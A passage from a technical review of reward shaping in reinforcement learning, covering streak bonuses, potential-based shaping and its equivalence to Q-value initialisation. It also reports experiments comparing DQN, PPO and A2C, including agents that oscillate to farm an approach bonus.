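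Repayment removes the preference for easy work. Take the earlier choice between the easy job (worth 1, 95 per cent success) and the hard job (worth 2, 60 per cent success), in episodes of ten attempts with β = 0.1. With the ordinary bonus, an agent that always takes the easy job averages 9.5 in task reward and 3.6 in bonus, a total of 13.1. Always taking the hard job gives 12 and 0.7, a total of 12.7. With repayment, the net bonus is zero for either job, so the hard job gives the higher total, 12 against 9.5. A long streak also stops being a reason for caution. An agent that fails after ten successes loses 4.5, but it would lose the same 4.5 at the end of the episode anyway.

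This works only if the learning algorithm has access to k. Without k, Q-learning compares the two jobs only on their average immediate reward, so the whole deduction for losing the streak counts against the job that happened to break it. Over a long series of attempts with β = 0.01, very little discounting and an agent that mostly takes easy jobs, a failure deducts 3.6 on average. The easy job then appears better by about 1.1, although the hard job is better by 0.25. An ordinary streak bonus of the same size would not reverse the ranking for this agent, so hiding k makes the potential-based version more misleading than the bonus it was meant to correct.

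Discounting changes the size of the payments. With γ = 0.9 per attempt, the potential βk(k − 1)/2 pays at most 4.5β for a success, at a streak length of 9 or 10. The payment then falls to zero at 19 and is negative for longer streaks. The best policy is still unchanged, but the term no longer resembles a streak bonus. To pay exactly βk, the designer has to add interest to the potential:

Φ(k + 1) = (Φ(k) + βk)/γ

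A failure after ten successes then reduces the reward by about 68β instead of 45β. This potential is safe only if every episode ends. It grows so fast that the proof no longer applies to endless tasks, where an agent that never failed would never lose the extra reward it had collected.

Taking the bonus back also removes the main incentive a streak bonus creates, which is to be more reliable than the task reward justifies. The bonus then reflects only a guess that the agent is in a promising situation when its streak is long. If attempts are independent, this guess is wrong, because the length of the streak does not help predict the next attempt. A designer who wants consecutive successes for their own sake should therefore include them in the task reward.

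### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For an agent that keeps its Q-values in a table, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting with different Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first appeared in 2003) compares a shaped agent whose Q-values start at zero with an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at Φ(s) for every action in state s. If both agents have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

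In the corridor, when the shaped agent first moves from A to B, its target is the shaping term of 0.25, which is 0.25 above its starting estimate of 0. The unshaped agent's target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is also 0.25 above its starting estimate of 0.2. The differences match because the unshaped agent's starting estimates already include the potentials that the shaped agent receives through its reward.

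The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The shaped and unshaped agents therefore choose each action with the same probability if they choose by comparing Q-values, for instance by usually taking the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this result unrealistically strict because the proof assumes that both agents see the same sequence of samples. This assumption is less restrictive than it seems for agents that store their values in tables, because if two agents always have the same action probabilities, they also produce any given sequence of experiences with the same probability.

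Neural networks are a more serious limit. A network has no separate entry for each state, so the designer would have to train it to output Φ before learning began, and every later update would also shift its estimates for other states. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks. Wiewiora thought that shaping might still have an advantage over starting values in continuous state spaces, because the designer can choose any function as the potential, including one that the agent's representation cannot express. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potentials that change during training also have no equivalent starting table, by showing that the two agents' estimates drift apart as soon as a potential changes.

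Khabibullaev and Dandekar show a related result for algorithms with a critic, such as PPO. Once the critic has learned the shaped value V − Φ, the estimated advantages equal those of an unshaped agent whose critic has learned V, so shaping affects the policy only while the critic's estimates are still wrong. The match is exact only if the algorithm handles the ends of episodes correctly and does not rescale rewards during training, though many PPO programs do rescale them.

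### Speed, safety and early stopping

Policy invariance does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora notes that when Q-values start below their true values, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. A badly chosen potential can have the same effect. Müller and Kudenko found in their 2025 experiments that even adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can change the speed of learning, although the preferences between those states stay the same.

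The guarantee also does not cover how the agent behaves while it is learning. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, stepping into lava ended the episode with no task reward. Their potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and was 0 in the lava, as the rule for endings requires. When the potential was based on straight-line distance, stepping into lava halfway along the route earned about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, an agent that dies collects no more shaping reward than one that reaches the goal. But an untrained agent has not yet learned this, and the straight-line potential more than doubled the number of deaths early in training.

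If training stops early, shaping can also leave the agent with a worse policy. Suppose the designer of the corridor guesses wrongly and sets Φ(A) = 0.5 and Φ(B) = 0.2. The robot starts with all Q-values at zero, tries each of the four moves once and replaces each estimate with its target. Its estimate is now −0.05 for waiting in A and −0.32 for moving to B, so if training stopped here, it would wait in A forever. After a second round, the estimate for moving to B includes the reward at the door and rises to 0.4, while the estimate for waiting falls to about −0.1.

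## Streak bonuses with off-policy and on-policy algorithms

No theorem establishes how an ordinary streak bonus affects learning, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The most direct evidence is from Dong and colleagues, who trained their desktop program, ComputerAgent, with and without a streak bonus. They used one off-policy algorithm, DQN, and two on-policy ones, PPO and A2C, and concluded that the bonus helps off-policy learning most. DQN did gain most, but it differs from PPO and A2C in more than its replay buffer, so its larger gain may have another cause.

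### The ComputerAgent experiment

Dong and colleagues wrote 135 desktop tasks, such as copying text or managing files, each with a single correct sequence of actions. Ninety tasks need fewer than eight actions and the other 45 need eight or more. At each step, a part of the program called the manager picks a type of action: a single key, a key combination, a mouse action or a control signal such as "wait" or "stop". A sub-policy then fills in the details, such as which key to press. The manager earns reward when its choice matches the next type in the correct sequence, plus a streak bonus for consecutive matches. The sub-policies have their own reward and streak bonus. The program gets feedback on every action, so the task reward is not sparse.

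Each agent trained for 100,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, with three runs per setting. Precision is the share of the agent's actions that match the correct sequence, recall is the share of the correct sequence that the agent carries out, and F1 combines the two. The table shows each score as a percentage, first without the bonus and then with it.

| Algorithm | Precision | Recall | F1 | Normalised reward |
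|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 78.0 → 80.8 | 71.0 → 82.0 | 72.5 → 81.3 | 71.8 → 89.5 |
| PPO | 74.4 → 67.8 | 60.6 → 67.7 | 60.8 → 65.6 | 63.0 → 65.6 |
| A2C | 75.1 → 78.0 | 50.6 → 53.6 | 52.7 → 56.2 | 49.0 → 49.0 |

DQN's reward gain of 17.7 points is far larger than the standard deviations of its runs, which were below 2 points. PPO's gain of 2.6 points is smaller than the standard deviation of its runs with the bonus (5.63), so it may be due to chance. The gap between the two gains is about four times its standard error, which suggests that the algorithms responded differently.

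However, DQN's scores also varied for reasons unrelated to the bonus. In another test, Dong and colleagues described the state to DQN with six to twelve numbers instead of the usual five. They call the effect of adding numbers minimal, but F1 in these runs was 73.0 to 75.5, six to eight points below the main model. This unexplained gap is nearly as large as the F1 gain from the bonus, though the corresponding gap in normalised reward is only about six points.

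The bonus also made PPO less precise. Based on the averages, for every ten actions in a correct sequence, PPO took about 6.1 correct and 2.1 wrong actions without the bonus, and 6.8 correct and 3.2 wrong ones with it. DQN's correct actions rose from 7.1 to 8.2 with the bonus, while its wrong actions stayed at about two. PPO may have taken the extra actions because the agent decides when to stop, and a streak bonus makes continuing more rewarding.

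Normalised reward is harder to interpret than F1. Dong and colleagues say that it runs from 0 to 1, but not whether it includes the bonus. If it does, and if 1 is the highest reward available under the formula used in training, a bonus can lower the score for the same behaviour. An agent that makes one mistake, on the fifth action of ten, would score 90 per cent without a bonus but only 45 per cent with a linear bonus as large as the basic reward, because the mistake splits a run of ten into runs of four and five. The reward figures would then understate DQN's improvement.

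The score may include the bonus. On the hard tasks, A2C with the bonus carried out 13 per cent of the correct actions but earned only about 2 per cent of the normalised reward. A score that depends heavily on long runs would produce this gap, but so would the penalties for repetition and delay. F1 avoids the problem because it counts only actions. The algorithms differ less on F1, with gains of 8.8, 4.8 and 3.5 points.

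These F1 gains could also have a cause other than replay. A streak bonus gives the strongest incentive to agents that already succeed often, and DQN was the most accurate of the three without it. If each algorithm's recall without the bonus approximates its probability of choosing the right action, then in a task of six actions with a linear bonus, the slope of the average bonus per action with respect to that probability is about 3.5β for DQN, 2.5β for PPO and 1.8β for A2C. The F1 gains are in the same order and roughly the same proportions. Three algorithms are too few to test this explanation, but if it is right, an equally accurate on-policy algorithm would have gained about as much as DQN.

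The results by task length are consistent with this. With the bonus, normalised reward on the simple tasks was 92.1 per cent for DQN, 85.7 for PPO and 71.3 for A2C. On the hard tasks it was 60.8, 12.3 and 2.2 per cent respectively, so PPO and A2C can rarely have built long streaks on the tasks that allowed them. Dong and colleagues do not report this breakdown for agents without the bonus.

Exploration may matter too. DQN's probability of taking a random action falls from 1 to 0.007 in this experiment, and at 0.007, 93 per cent of ten-action sequences contain no random action. PPO and A2C instead draw every action from a probability distribution. If the right action has a probability of 90 per cent at each step, only 35 per cent of ten-action sequences are entirely correct. DQN can therefore collect long streaks as soon as it ranks the right actions first, while PPO must first give those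 actions probabilities close to 1. Researchers could separate these explanations by shrinking DQN's replay buffer without changing how it explores, or by starting PPO from a policy as accurate as DQN's.

The size of the bonus is uncertain as well. The main text gives 5 for the manager and 1 for the sub-policies, while the appendix gives 2 for each. The paper describes a bonus that grows with consecutive correct choices but does not give the formula. The appendix sets the manager's basic reward for a correct choice at 2. If the bonus rose by 2 with each consecutive correct choice after the first, it equalled the basic reward at the second and was five times as large at the sixth.

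Finally, the experiment was unlikely to show whether a streak bonus makes an agent prefer easy work, which is one of the main risks of such a bonus. The training program chose the tasks, and each task had only one correct sequence, so the agent could lengthen a streak only by doing its assigned task correctly.

### How a late reward reaches earlier actions

Replay could still have contributed to DQN's gain, because it helps a large reward at the end of a streak influence the value estimates of the actions that led to it. Q-learning passes reward backwards by bootstrapping, or calculating the target for one estimate from another. Suppose an agent takes ten correct actions and the last one earns a bonus of 9β. Each update can carry this bonus back by only one action.

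Without replay, the agent would have to repeat the sequence about ten times before the first action got any credit for the final bonus. Replay lets the agent learn from stored transitions without repeating them. If the buffer held only these ten transitions and every update fully replaced the old estimate, the bonus would reach the first action after about 100 random draws on average.

The process is less reliable in a full-sized buffer. With the common DQN settings, the program draws each transition about eight times before discarding it, so the reward from a single successful run can travel back about eight actions on average. In practice it travels less far, because each update moves an estimate only part of the way to its target and the older copy of the network adds a delay.

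On-policy algorithms can pass a reward back many steps in a single update. PPO usually does this with generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the critic's prediction errors at later steps. Each error's weight is multiplied by γλ for every step of delay, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With the common values γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a reward ten steps later still has 54 per cent of its weight. The drawback is that every action before the reward gets some credit, including those that did not help.

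Dong and colleagues list a shorter formula for both PPO and A2C, in which the estimated advantage is

r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Under this formula, an early action gets credit for a later streak bonus only once the critic has learned that the next state is valuable. The critic has to learn this from fresh data, without a replay buffer. If the program used the formula as written, the on-policy algorithms had a disadvantage that standard PPO does not have.

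### Hidden streaks and noisy targets

If the agent cannot see the streak length k, the bonus makes DQN's targets noisy. For an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, k has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 9.5. With v = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward for a success averages 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.95, even when the agent takes the same action in the same visible state.

This noise makes Q-learning overestimate values, because its target uses the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose two actions are equally good and the program has averaged ten successes for each. The higher of the two estimates will be about 0.17 too high on average, because one action happened to coincide with longer streaks. Double DQN, a common variant, reduces this bias by choosing the next action with one network and estimating its value with another.

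With a replay buffer, DQN's estimate of the bonus lags behind its improving policy. If half the attempts in the buffer date from when the agent succeeded 50 per cent of the time and half from when it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the average bonus for a success in the buffer is about 6.1β, compared with 9β for the current policy. DQN therefore underestimates the bonus until newer experience replaces the old. An on-policy algorithm estimates the average from the current policy's attempts, but it has fewer of them.

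Hiding the streak length k should hurt DQN more than a policy-gradient method that uses full returns, because those returns include later streak bonuses and the method's derivation does not require the Markov condition. The hidden streak length therefore cannot explain why DQN gained most from the bonus.

It is also unclear how well the streak length was hidden in ComputerAgent. The agent received a "pointer position", which might be the position of the mouse pointer, but the appendix also uses "pointer" for the agent's place in the correct sequence. If the agent could see that place and the number of steps taken, the two would match until its first mistake, and it could infer the streak length from them. After a mistake, it could no longer be sure of the streak length.

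### Rewards stored under an old formula

Stored rewards go out of date if the designer changes the bonus during training, just as they do when a potential changes. With v = 1 and β = 0.1, a success at k = 8 earns 1.8. If the designer later halves β, the same success should earn 1.4, but the buffer still contains 1.8. With a buffer of one million transitions, half the stored rewards are out of date 500,000 steps after the change.

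The designer can avoid this by storing the components of the reward instead of the total. For a streak bonus, these are the job's value, whether the attempt succeeded, and the streak length k at the time. The program then calculates the reward with the current formula whenever it draws the transition. It has to store k because it cannot work out the number of earlier successes from a single transition.

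*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) uses the same idea to learn from several reward formulas at once. The agents act according to one fixed formula and store its components, such as progress and energy use. During training, about half the updates use this formula and the rest use alternatives. In one version, the alternatives multiply each component's weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. Across 23 simulated control tasks, this version improved performance on the original reward by about 10 per cent.

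In a test on 18 tasks, agents performed worse when Nauman and colleagues removed the information about which formula applied to each update. This suggests that, with a streak bonus, mixing rewards calculated with old and new values of β would be harmful unless the agent also receives β as an input. Recalculating all rewards with the current β avoids the mixture.

Even when stored rewards are recalculated, DQN's learning target shifts each time the formula changes. A designer could instead change the formula only at set intervals and empty the buffer each time, but this loses much of the benefit of replay. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options. On-policy algorithms avoid outdated stored rewards, but their critics still have to adapt whenever the formula changes.

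### Potential-based shaping as a baseline

Potential-based shaping affects policy-gradient methods differently from Q-learning. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the program changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the average of

Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Gₜ

Here π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability the policy gives the action taken at step t. The gradient ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely, and Gₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards.

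With a final potential of zero, the shaping terms from step t onwards add up to −Φ(sₜ). Shaping therefore replaces Gₜ with Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). To find the effect on the average update, take any state s and average the extra part over the possible actions:

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) Φ(s) = Φ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = Φ(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because π∇log π equals ∇π and Φ(s) is the same for every action. The second holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The potential therefore does not change the average direction of the update. A quantity that can be subtracted from the return without changing that average is called a baseline.

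A baseline does affect how much individual updates vary. Suppose a policy with one parameter chooses between two equally likely actions, which have returns of 1 and 0.8. The gradient is 0.5 after the first action and −0.5 after the second.

| Potential | Update after first action | Update after second action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

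All three potentials give the same average update. A potential of 0.9, which equals the average return, removes the variation, while a potential of 3 more than doubles it.

A full-return policy gradient therefore gets no guidance from the potential before the first success. While every task return is zero, the average update is also zero, however accurate the potential is. The potential makes individual updates nonzero, but they only move the policy at random.

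The same reasoning applies to the potential-based streak bonus, which is deducted after a failure. Its potential depends on k, which is fixed before the agent chooses its next action, so the potential is a valid baseline even if the agent cannot see k. A full-return method therefore avoids the false preference for easy jobs that this bonus can create in Q-learning when the streak is hidden. An ordinary streak bonus is not a baseline, because the action affects later bonuses.

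### Shorter returns and learned critics

Most practical methods replace part of the return with a critic's estimate, and the potential can then guide learning. If the method adds up n real rewards and uses the critic for the rest, shaping adds

γⁿΦ(sₜ₊ₙ) − Φ(sₜ)

to the estimated advantage. The first part depends on where the agent went, so it isn't a baseline.

For example, suppose a robot is 50 moves from a door, with a potential of minus the distance divided by 50, γ = 0.99 and n = 5. If the critic's estimates are still zero, ending three squares closer gives an advantage of about 0.11, and ending three squares farther away gives about −0.01. The robot can therefore learn which way to go before it has ever reached the door. Once the critic has learned the shaped values, its estimates cancel these differences.

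In generalised advantage estimation, λ controls how much the potential can guide learning in this way. Before the critic has learned anything about the potential, shaping adds

−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + …]

The expression reduces to the baseline −Φ(sₜ) when λ = 1 and to the ordinary one-step shaping term when λ = 0. At λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, the potentials of later states have a combined weight of up to 0.83, spread over many steps.

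In the example, a robot that stands still also gets an advantage of about 0.05, because its potential is negative and discounting makes the later potential less negative. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether this small reward for standing still can trap PPO. Their agents had to find the one opening in a wall while seeing only a five-by-five area. With a potential based on the shortest path, three of ten runs never learned the task. In those runs, agents collected 2.5 to 2.8 units of undiscounted reward in episodes that ran out of time, more than the 2.1 for reaching the goal.

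Khabibullaev and Dandekar then added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, while all ten runs without shaping succeeded, so the reward for standing still cannot fully explain the failures. They suggest that the critic may not have been able to learn the shaped values from such a limited view, or that rescaling the rewards caused the problem, but they did not test either idea.

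A potential-based streak bonus causes a similar problem when the critic's input doesn't include k. The critic can't learn values that depend on k, so it never fully cancels the potential, and some of the noise remains in PPO's updates.

### Growing bonuses and constant shifts

A streak bonus also raises the average reward as the agent improves. With v = 1 and β = 0.1, the average reward per attempt rises from 0.55 at a success rate of 50 per cent to 1.71 at 90 per cent. With γ = 0.99 per attempt, the average value of a state in an endless task rises from about 55 to about 171. The critic has to learn this change as well as the much smaller differences between actions.

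Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task raises all values by c/(1 − γ). The best policy stays the same, but when the values are large, a small percentage error in estimating them can hide the differences between states. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cycle of three states with a reward of 3 once per cycle. At γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the average reward of 1 from every reward changes these values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

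Naik and colleagues call this subtraction reward centering. An on-policy algorithm can simply keep a running average of its rewards. An off-policy algorithm learns about one policy from experience that another produced, so a running average may describe the wrong policy. For off-policy algorithms, Naik and colleagues instead adjust the average using the errors in the value estimates. In an endless task with a growing streak bonus, centering would remove most of the rise in the overall level.

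Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested one on-policy algorithm, PPO, and four off-policy algorithms, including DQN, on simulated robots and Atari games converted into endless tasks. All five performed poorly when the same constant was added to every reward, and centering the rewards removed this sensitivity. On-policy learning therefore does not protect an algorithm from a change in the level of reward.

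In value-based algorithms such as DQN, adding a constant to every reward also changes exploration. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, note that a neural network's value estimates usually start near zero. A positive constant raises the true values well above zero, so untried actions look worse than they are and the agent tends to repeat familiar ones. A negative constant makes untried actions look better and encourages exploration. In a grid maze with a reward only at the goal, a negative shift helped Q-learning more than a novelty bonus based on visit counts.

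A streak bonus may affect DQN in a similar way to a constant bonus, even though its size varies. As streaks grow, DQN's value estimates for familiar successful actions rise, while those for rarely tried actions may stay near their starting values. The agent then becomes less likely to look for alternatives. This would have done little harm in ComputerAgent, because each task had only one correct sequence. In a task with several strategies, the bonus could make DQN settle on the first reliable one.

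These results do not apply directly to episodic tasks, where a constant shift can change the best policy. A negative shift penalizes the agent at every step, which encourages it to end episodes quickly, as *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) explains. A positive shift encourages it to prolong them.

### Clipping and normalisation

Many programs change rewards before the agent learns from them, which can remove or distort a streak bonus. Programs that learn Atari games often keep only the sign of each reward, as Wan and colleagues describe, so every positive reward becomes 1. A success then earns 1 at every streak length, and the bonus disappears. If the program instead limits rewards to a maximum, the bonus grows until the reward reaches the limit and then stops growing, as it does with a cap on k.

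Clipping can also break a potential-based streak bonus. With β = 0.1 and no discounting, a run of ten successes earns 4.5 in shaping reward, and the next failure should subtract 4.5. If the program clips each shaping term to between −1 and 1, the failure subtracts only 1. The agent keeps 3.5, so the bonus again favours easy, reliable work.

Normalisation divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, or of the spread of returns. Dividing the whole reward by one number keeps the bonus the same size relative to the task reward. But the divisor grows as streaks get longer, so a success with no streak before it produces a smaller learning signal late in training than early on. Rewards normalised before they enter a replay buffer also become outdated as the divisor changes.

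Bahrpeyma suggests tracking the task reward and the shaping term separately, and normalising them separately where appropriate. Separate normalisation would remove most of the growth in a streak bonus. As the success rate rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the standard deviation of the streak length rises from about 1.4 to 9.5. If the bonus is divided by this standard deviation, its average grows only about 1.3-fold instead of ninefold. The designer would keep a stable learning signal but lose most of the extra incentive for reliability.

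### Reward sensitivity in a local-search study

*Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (Molinghen, Delecluse and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a different setting, that changing the reward affected double DQN more than PPO. The study used reinforcement learning to guide local search, which starts with a rough solution and improves it step by step. At each step, the agent chose what kind of change to try, such as moving one stop on a delivery route. The problems were finding a short tour of many cities, planning pickups and deliveries within time windows, and ordering cars on an assembly line. Both algorithms learned from scratch on each problem instance.

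Molinghen and colleagues first considered rewarding each change by how much it reduced the cost. Fixing a broken constraint, such as a missed delivery, could reduce the cost by orders of magnitude more than an ordinary improvement. The network then learned to predict either the large rewards or the small ones accurately, but not both. A multiplicative streak bonus can cause the same problem.

To reduce the range, they tried a reward equal to the base-10 logarithm of the improvement. This changed what the agent should prefer. Three improvements of 10 earn a total of 3, while one improvement of 100 earns only 2, even though it lowers the cost by more than three times as much. Taking the logarithm of a streak bonus would similarly change which runs of success earn the most. The third reward combined a bonus for any improvement with terms for computing time and improvement per unit of time.

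On the delivery problem, double DQN performed about as well as most other methods with the time-based reward. With the logarithmic reward, it did worst and stopped improving at about 33 per cent from the best known cost. PPO's results differed less between the two rewards, and it came close to the best method, which reached about 15 per cent. On the city tours, double DQN stopped improving early with both rewards. On the assembly line, the researchers used only the plain cost reduction, so they did not measure sensitivity to the choice of reward.

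Molinghen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the algorithms choose actions. Double DQN acts directly on its value estimates, so a reward that is hard to predict affects its behaviour immediately. PPO uses its value estimates only to train a separate policy. Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch, which makes the updates less dependent on the size of the rewards.

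This explanation concerns value-based learning rather than replay, and it could also account for part of the ComputerAgent result. An algorithm that is more sensitive to its reward can gain more from a helpful bonus and lose more from a misleading one. But the local-search study compared whole reward functions and didn't test the effect of adding a single term. Double DQN and PPO also differed in both replay and how they used value estimates, so the study can't show which difference made double DQN more sensitive.

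## When shaping speeds learning and when it slows it

A shaping term can speed up learning by giving the agent useful feedback earlier, reducing how far ahead it has to plan, or reducing how many states it has to visit. None of these benefits is guaranteed. In one preregistered study, one potential function made PPO agents learn a navigation task much faster, a second made no clear difference, and a simple bonus for approaching the goal stopped every agent from learning.

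### Earlier feedback

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a door, with γ = 0.99. When the robot is 10 steps from the door, the Q-value of stepping towards it is 1.8 higher than that of stepping away from it. At 500 steps, the difference is 0.013, while both Q-values are close to −99. A 1 per cent error in estimating either value is then about 75 times as large as the difference the robot has to detect.

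Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded attempts. The method adds reward at recorded states that bring the agent closer to the goal, according to a separately trained value function. On standard movement and manipulation benchmarks, the method did better on average than a comparable algorithm without the extra reward.

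A potential can also provide earlier feedback. If the potential equals minus the distance to the door, the immediate rewards for a step towards the door and a step away from it differ by 1.98, however far away the door is. This larger difference helps only while the robot is learning. Potential-based shaping changes both Q-values by the same amount, so once the estimates are accurate, the difference between them is 0.013 again.

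### A shorter planning horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure how far ahead an agent has to plan in a task. Their measure comes from an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which chooses the actions of an episode one at a time. For each choice, GORP tries every possible sequence of k actions m times, finishing the episode with random actions each time. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return.

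With A possible actions and episodes of T steps, GORP takes T²Aᵏm steps in total, which equals T²Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy.

Suppose an episode has ten steps with two possible actions each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1. After a correct first action, random play completes the sequence once in 512 attempts on average. GORP therefore needs many random continuations to distinguish the correct first action from the wrong one, so H is about 9 and the search takes about 45,000 steps. If every correct action instead earns 1 until the first mistake, one continuation per action is enough, H falls to 1, and GORP finds the best policy in 200 steps.

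Laidlaw and colleagues also proved an upper bound on H. Let Qᵏ be the expected return of an action if the agent then chooses its next k − 1 actions as well as possible and acts at random after that. Let Δᵏ be the gap in Qᵏ between the best action in a state and the next best, and V* the value of the state under an optimal policy. Then

H ≤ k + max log_A(QᵏV*/(Δᵏ)²) + log_A(6 ln(2TAᵏ))

where the maximum covers all actions in the states that an optimal policy visits. The theorem assumes a deterministic task with a fixed starting state, a finite number of actions and no negative rewards. It also assumes that the action with the highest Qᵏ is always optimal. In a fifty-step version of the example, the bound is about 55 with the single final reward and about 11 with a reward for every correct action until the first mistake. Extra reward should therefore help most when it makes good actions stand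 out even if the agent acts at random afterwards.

The last assumption often holds. Laidlaw and colleagues computed exact values for 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks. In 104 of them, the action with the best average result when followed by random play was always optimal. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks but only 15 of the other 51.

However, a potential that is zero at the end of every episode cannot lower the effective horizon. GORP compares the returns of complete episodes, and this shaping changes all the returns from a given state by the same amount, so GORP picks the same actions as before. The effective horizon can fall only if the potential is nonzero at the end of some episodes, for instance at a time limit, or if the extra reward does not come from a potential. PPO and DQN can still benefit from the shaping because they use estimates in place of part of the return.

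Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 77 shaped versions of 33 small grid tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure, which leaves out all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, had correlations of 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. The older measure may suit DQN better because DQN computes its targets from only one step ahead.

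Shaping usually changed training time only slightly in these tests. Theories that ignore the reward predict no change, and they were wrong by a median factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. Predictions from the effective horizon were wrong by factors of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, so the effective horizon was better at ranking the effects of shaping than at predicting their size.

### Fewer states worth visiting

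An agent can also save time by ruling out parts of the environment. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses an algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action and adds a bonus for rarely tried ones. The designer guesses the value of every state. The algorithm scales its bonuses by this guess and caps each value estimate at β times the guess, where β allows for error.

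For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze, where the optimal value is 0.8, and the goal is to the left. If the guess for the first square on the right is 0.4 and β is 1.5, the estimate for that square cannot exceed 0.6. The agent soon stops going right and never searches the squares beyond it.

The theorem limits regret, the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with an optimal policy. For N episodes of L steps, with A actions, the main term grows in proportion to

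Lβṽ√(SAN)

where ṽ is the largest guessed value and S is the number of states that the guess does not rule out. Without a guess, S includes every state and L² replaces Lβṽ. Ruling out half the states halves the number of episodes that the bound allows for reaching a given average loss. The proof requires a finite number of states, rewards between 0 and 1, and an optimal value that never exceeds β times the guess.

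In simulations, the guess helped most in a corridor that ran both ways from the start, because the agent could ignore one side. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. Poor guesses did little harm on an open grid but slowed learning considerably in the corridors, which had few routes to the goal. Gupta and colleagues did not add the guess to the reward, so their theorem does not cover PPO or DQN with an ordinary shaping term.

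### The choice of potential in a navigation task

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the choice of potential by changing only the reward. Their agents crossed a small grid divided by a line of wall or lava with a single opening, and the map changed every episode. Each agent saw only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five area and had no memory. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, with less for slower routes, and stepping into lava ended the episode with nothing. They trained 160 PPO agents for 3 million steps each, ten per condition, and chose the main comparisons in advance.

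Both potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other on the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. A third kind of extra reward, the approach bonus, was given when the agent reduced its straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away.

The table gives the area under the success curve, which is the average success rate over all of training. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs never learned, meaning they ended with a success rate below 10 per cent.

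| Extra reward | Wall, wide view | Wall, narrow view | Lava, wide view | Lava, narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) |
| Shortest-path potential plus 1 | – | 0.61 (2) | – | – |
| Straight-line potential with lava penalty | – | – | 0.47 (1) | – |
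| Approach bonus | 0.00 (10) | – | 0.00 (10) | – |

The shortest-path potential helped on the lava task. Its advantage over no shaping was only just significant with the wide view (p = 0.0499), but the evidence was stronger with the narrow view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference with either view.

The unshaped agents mainly had trouble finding the opening in the lava line. With the wide view, 88 per cent of their late episodes that timed out ended before they had crossed the line. The shortest path leads through the opening, while the straight line often leads to the lava. Episodes that timed out before the crossing made up 6 per cent of the total with the shortest-path potential and 23 per cent with the straight-line potential.

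On the wall task with the wide view, unshaped agents already learned quickly, so shaping could not help much. With the narrow view, the straight-line potential slowed learning (p = 0.002). The shortest-path potential had an even lower average, but the difference from no shaping was not significant (p = 0.22) because the runs varied so much; agents learned well in seven and never learned in three.

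The shortest-path potential also used information the agents lacked, since Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated it from the full map. Its success on the lava task therefore partly reflects the value of having a map, and a designer without one could not have calculated it.

None of the 20 agents with the approach bonus learned the task. They moved back and forth to collect the bonus over and over, earning 11.0 to 11.5 in shaping reward per timed-out episode. Agents with the potential based on the same distance earned only 2.05 to 2.50 per timed-out episode.

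### Why shaping increased deaths

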